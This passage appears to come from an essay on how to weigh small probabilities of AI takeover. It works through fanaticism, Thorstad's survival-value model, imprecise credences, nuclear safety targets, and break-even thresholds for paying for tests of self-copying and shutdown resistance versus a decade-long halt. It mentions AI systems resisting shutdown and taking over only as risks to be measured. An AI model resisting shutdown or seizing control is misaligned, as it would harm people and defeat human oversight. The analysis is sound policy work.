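They suggest a better version, tail discounting, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two extreme ends, so it no longer matters how finely the outcomes are divided. But Kosonen argues that extinction would probably not be at either end, since there is a real chance of a future with so much suffering that it would be worse than extinction. If she is right, tail discounting would not ignore extinction, however unlikely it was. Many takeovers that left people alive would presumably be even further from the worst end.

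Tail discounting also has strange implications in other cases. Imagine a machine with a 10 percent chance of saving a thousand lives. An engineer changes it so that it would save ten thousand, but in one out of a hundred of those successes a fault would limit it to 999. The change is clearly an improvement. The engineer makes a thousand such changes in all, each multiplying the number saved without the fault by ten and reducing the number saved with it by one. The final machine has a 9.9 percent chance of saving an unimaginable number of people, and saves nobody if the fault occurs. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory that avoids fanaticism without giving up transitivity must, in some case like this, rank the final machine no higher than the original, although every change made it better.

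Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of discounting small probabilities leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences. Philosophers have not settled this dispute, but a forecaster whose estimate is 0.1 percent can decide how to act without a resolution.

### One person's effort

The chance that one person's effort prevents a catastrophe is far smaller than the chance of the catastrophe. Kosonen's paper considers a donor with $10,000. It assumes that the risk of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction is 0.1 percent over the next century, and that $1 billion spent on AI safety would reduce that risk by a hundredth. The donation would reduce the probability by one in 10 billion, which is below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds but far above Monton's.

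The same $10,000 would save about 2.5 lives if the donor spent it on mosquito nets. At a 0.1 percent risk, and counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the donation to AI safety would save 0.8 lives in expectation, so the nets are the better choice. At a 1 percent risk, it would save eight lives and be the better choice. The two options are equal at about 0.3 percent. Kosonen favors AI safety even at 0.1 percent because she also counts future people, which makes it the better choice if more than about 25 billion people can be expected to live in the far future. A donor who doesn't count future people can choose the nets on ordinary expected-value grounds, without treating any probability as zero.

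Treating such small chances as zero also causes a problem when many donors do it. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and thousands of people each control a rocket with a tiny chance of deflecting it. If they all ignore tiny chances, nobody fires and the asteroid hits, although firing all the rockets would almost certainly have stopped it. Kosonen therefore thinks people should consider their combined chance of making a difference.

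A reader of *Summary* objects that people who care only about consequences have no reason to do this. They can't control what everyone else does, so they should look only at the difference their own choice makes. The objection has some force for a donor but less for a government, which can decide what a whole group will do.

Even so, the combined effect of people acting together may still fall below a strict threshold. On Kosonen's assumptions, spending $1 billion reduces the risk by 1 in 100,000, which is below Buffon's threshold. A government following Buffon's rule could therefore have to take the danger seriously but ignore a billion-dollar programme to reduce it.

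### How much survival is worth

Thorstad argues that even people who accept expected value and care about future generations have exaggerated the benefits of reducing existential risk. In *High risk, low reward* he begins with a simple model by Toby Ord, in which every existential catastrophe is an extinction. Let v be the value of one century of human life, r the chance of extinction in each century, and W the expected value of humanity's whole future. People have to survive the present century to get its value and everything after it, so

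W = (1 − r) × (v + W), which gives W = v × (1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20 percent a century, the future is worth only four centuries, and if it is 0.1 percent, nearly a thousand. Surviving the present century is worth v + W, which equals v/r. A measure that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r. Its value is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v

Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk starts at 20 percent or 0.1 percent. A tenth of a higher risk is a larger reduction, but the future it protects is shorter because the danger returns every century, and the two effects cancel out.

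If AI causes only part of the total risk, a measure that reduces AI risk is worth f × a × v/r, where f is the fraction of AI risk it removes, a is the AI risk per century, v is the value of a century and r is the total risk per century. Suppose a is 0.1 percent and the measure cuts it by a tenth. With 8 billion people alive at any time, each living 80 years, a century contains about 10 billion lives. The measure is then worth 100 million lives if the total risk is 1 percent a century, and 5 million if it is 20 percent. Both numbers are far smaller than the trillion lives in Bostrom's scenario, but larger than the 800,000 we get by counting only people alive today. Thorstad's model is therefore a strong objection to the claim that nothing else matters by comparison, but it gives little reason to spend nothing on the problem.

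Bostrom's trillion depends on humanity lasting the full billion years. In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad calculates that even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long would require a risk below about two in a million per century. People today can do little about the risk a million years from now.

Other dangers also reduce the value of dealing with any single one. Thorstad re-examines a study of a $250 billion programme to prevent biological catastrophes, which would cost between 13 cents and $5 per year of life saved, according to one of the study's estimates. Allowing for a 20 percent total risk of extinction per century raises this to between $50 and $200. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so this change makes the programme roughly as cost-effective as they are, rather than far more so.

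The result changes if humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period followed by lasting safety. If total risk fell to 0.1 percent per century after this one, surviving the present century would be worth about a thousand centuries, and the measure against AI would be worth about a billion lives. Thorstad thinks the evidence for such a fall is poor. Someone who expects AI either to take over or to make humanity permanently safe will disagree.

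A commenter on *There's a typo in the title of this post* replies that Thorstad has found no mistake in anyone's moral mathematics, only questionable assumptions about future risk and population. This is fair, but those assumptions change the answer by a factor of thousands. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues against Thorstad that reducing existential risk is important, and gives 10⁵² as an example of how many people might live in the future. A number that large can outweigh almost any small probability, which brings back the problem of fanaticism.

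### Side effects, delay and other problems

Measures meant to reduce the risk might increase it. A law that slowed careful companies could give careless ones the lead, and a temporary pause could let computing power build up for a sudden jump. Cremer and Kemp (2021) warn in *Democratising Risk* that current ways of studying existential risk may increase harm. Suppose a measure has a 55 percent chance of cutting a 0.1 percent risk by a tenth and a 45 percent chance of raising it by a tenth. On average it cuts the risk by only a hundredth, so it saves 80,000 lives in expectation, instead of the 800,000 it would save if it were certain to work. If the two chances were equal, the expected number of lives saved would be zero.

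Delay can also harm people alive now. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI eventually prevented a tenth of those deaths by improving medicine, postponing it by a year would lead to about 6 million more deaths. A year's delay that cut a 0.1 percent risk of takeover by a tenth would save 800,000 lives in expectation, so it would do more harm than good. If the risk were 10 percent, the same delay would save 80 million.

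Sceptics who use this argument should check it against their other beliefs. If slow institutions delay the benefits of AI for years, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a one-year pause in building more capable models might set those benefits back by much less than a year, since hospitals would still be learning to use the models they already had.

Money and attention might also do more good elsewhere. Critics who call talk of extinction a distraction also say it attracts investment to AI and lets technology executives dominate the debate about regulation. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They add that more investment could pay for work on both present and future problems. The objection is stronger when the budget is fixed. An official who has to choose between AI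 and pandemics should compare how much the next million dollars would achieve against each, because the more likely danger may not be the cheaper one to reduce.

### When a credence is a range

All these calculations use a single probability. A forecaster who finds every precise number arbitrary might have an imprecise credence instead, which is a range such as 0.01 to 10 percent. The forecaster doesn't average the range into one number, because they think the evidence doesn't justify any particular way of averaging.

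Over this range of probabilities, a measure that cut the risk by a tenth would save between 80,000 and 80 million lives in expectation. If its cost is equivalent to 50,000 lives, it is worthwhile at every probability in the range, and if its cost is equivalent to 100 million, it is worthwhile at none. But if its cost is equivalent to a million lives, it is worthwhile at some probabilities and not at others, so the forecaster needs another rule for deciding.

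A permissive rule allows either choice. A cautious rule compares the worst cases. At 10 percent, doing nothing leaves 800 million expected deaths, while adopting the measure leaves 720 million plus the million from the measure itself, so the cautious rule favours the measure. Following this rule means acting as if the highest probability in the range were correct, which gives a lot of influence to whoever proposes the highest estimate. Others would put the burden of proof on the regulator and reject any measure that is not worthwhile at every probability in the range, in effect treating the lowest as correct. Narayanan and Kapoor's position on burdensome rules comes close to this.

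Uncertainty about whether the measure works can reverse the result of the cautious rule. If the measure might raise the risk by a tenth, its worst case is 880 million expected deaths plus its cost, and doing nothing looks safer. So an imprecise credence doesn't automatically support either regulation or inaction.

### Risks that governments already regulate

Governments already regulate risks much smaller than one in a thousand. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that, for people living near a nuclear power plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of their risk of dying in all other accidents. The commission also aims for at most one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Such an accident need not kill anyone. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 caused no known immediate deaths.

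Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the chance of an accident that would eventually kill a hundred people or more to be below one in 100,000 a year at any site, and its more ambitious objective is one in 10 million. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for airliners is that a failure likely to destroy the aircraft should have a probability of around one in a billion or less per hour of flight.

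A 0.1 percent chance of takeover by 2100, spread evenly over 74 years, is about one in 74,000 a year. A British nuclear site with that yearly chance of an accident killing a hundred people would miss the regulator's target. A 1 percent chance by 2100 is about one in 7,400 a year, which is higher than the American target for core damage at a single reactor.

The comparison with reactors is imperfect, because engineers can estimate a reactor's risk by testing pumps and valves and studying how often they have failed, whereas estimates of takeover rest mostly on judgement. Nuclear regulators also usually know what would help, such as a second pump or a thicker wall, while AI regulators have fewer proven remedies. But a government that rejects a measure against takeover only because it considers a one-in-a-thousand chance too small to matter would be holding AI to a much looser standard than reactors.

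### Measures for 0.1 percent and for 10 percent

The probability at which a measure starts to be worthwhile is

p = C/(f × N)

C is the measure's cost, expressed in lives, f is the fraction by which it cuts the risk, and N is the number of people a takeover would kill. With N at 8 billion, the answer varies greatly from one measure to another.

Suppose that a government spends $200 million on independent tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves or resist shutdown. The same money would save 40,000 lives if the government spent it on mosquito nets. If the tests cut the risk of takeover by only a hundredth, they are worthwhile at any probability above 0.05 percent:

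40,000/(0.01 × 8,000,000,000) = 0.0005

A worldwide ten-year halt to the development of more capable AI is much harder to justify. If a year's delay results in 6 million deaths, ten years would result in 60 million. A halt that cut the risk of takeover by a tenth would save more lives in expectation than it lost only if the probability of takeover were above 7.5 percent. For a halt that cut the risk by half, the threshold would be 1.5 percent, so supporters can strengthen their case by showing that people would use the ten years well. If the probability is 0.1 percent, even a halt that removed the risk completely would save only 8 million lives in expectation, compared with the 60 million lost through delay.

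Both of these thresholds would be ten times higher if only one takeover in ten would kill everyone and nothing else about a takeover counted as a loss. The tests would then no longer be worthwhile at a probability of 0.1 percent. Counting future generations would lower both thresholds.

On the original assumptions, a government that puts the risk at 0.1 percent and one that puts it at 10 percent should both pay for the tests, but only the second should support the halt. The tests might also narrow the gap between their estimates, because a positive result would give the first government a reason to raise its estimate.
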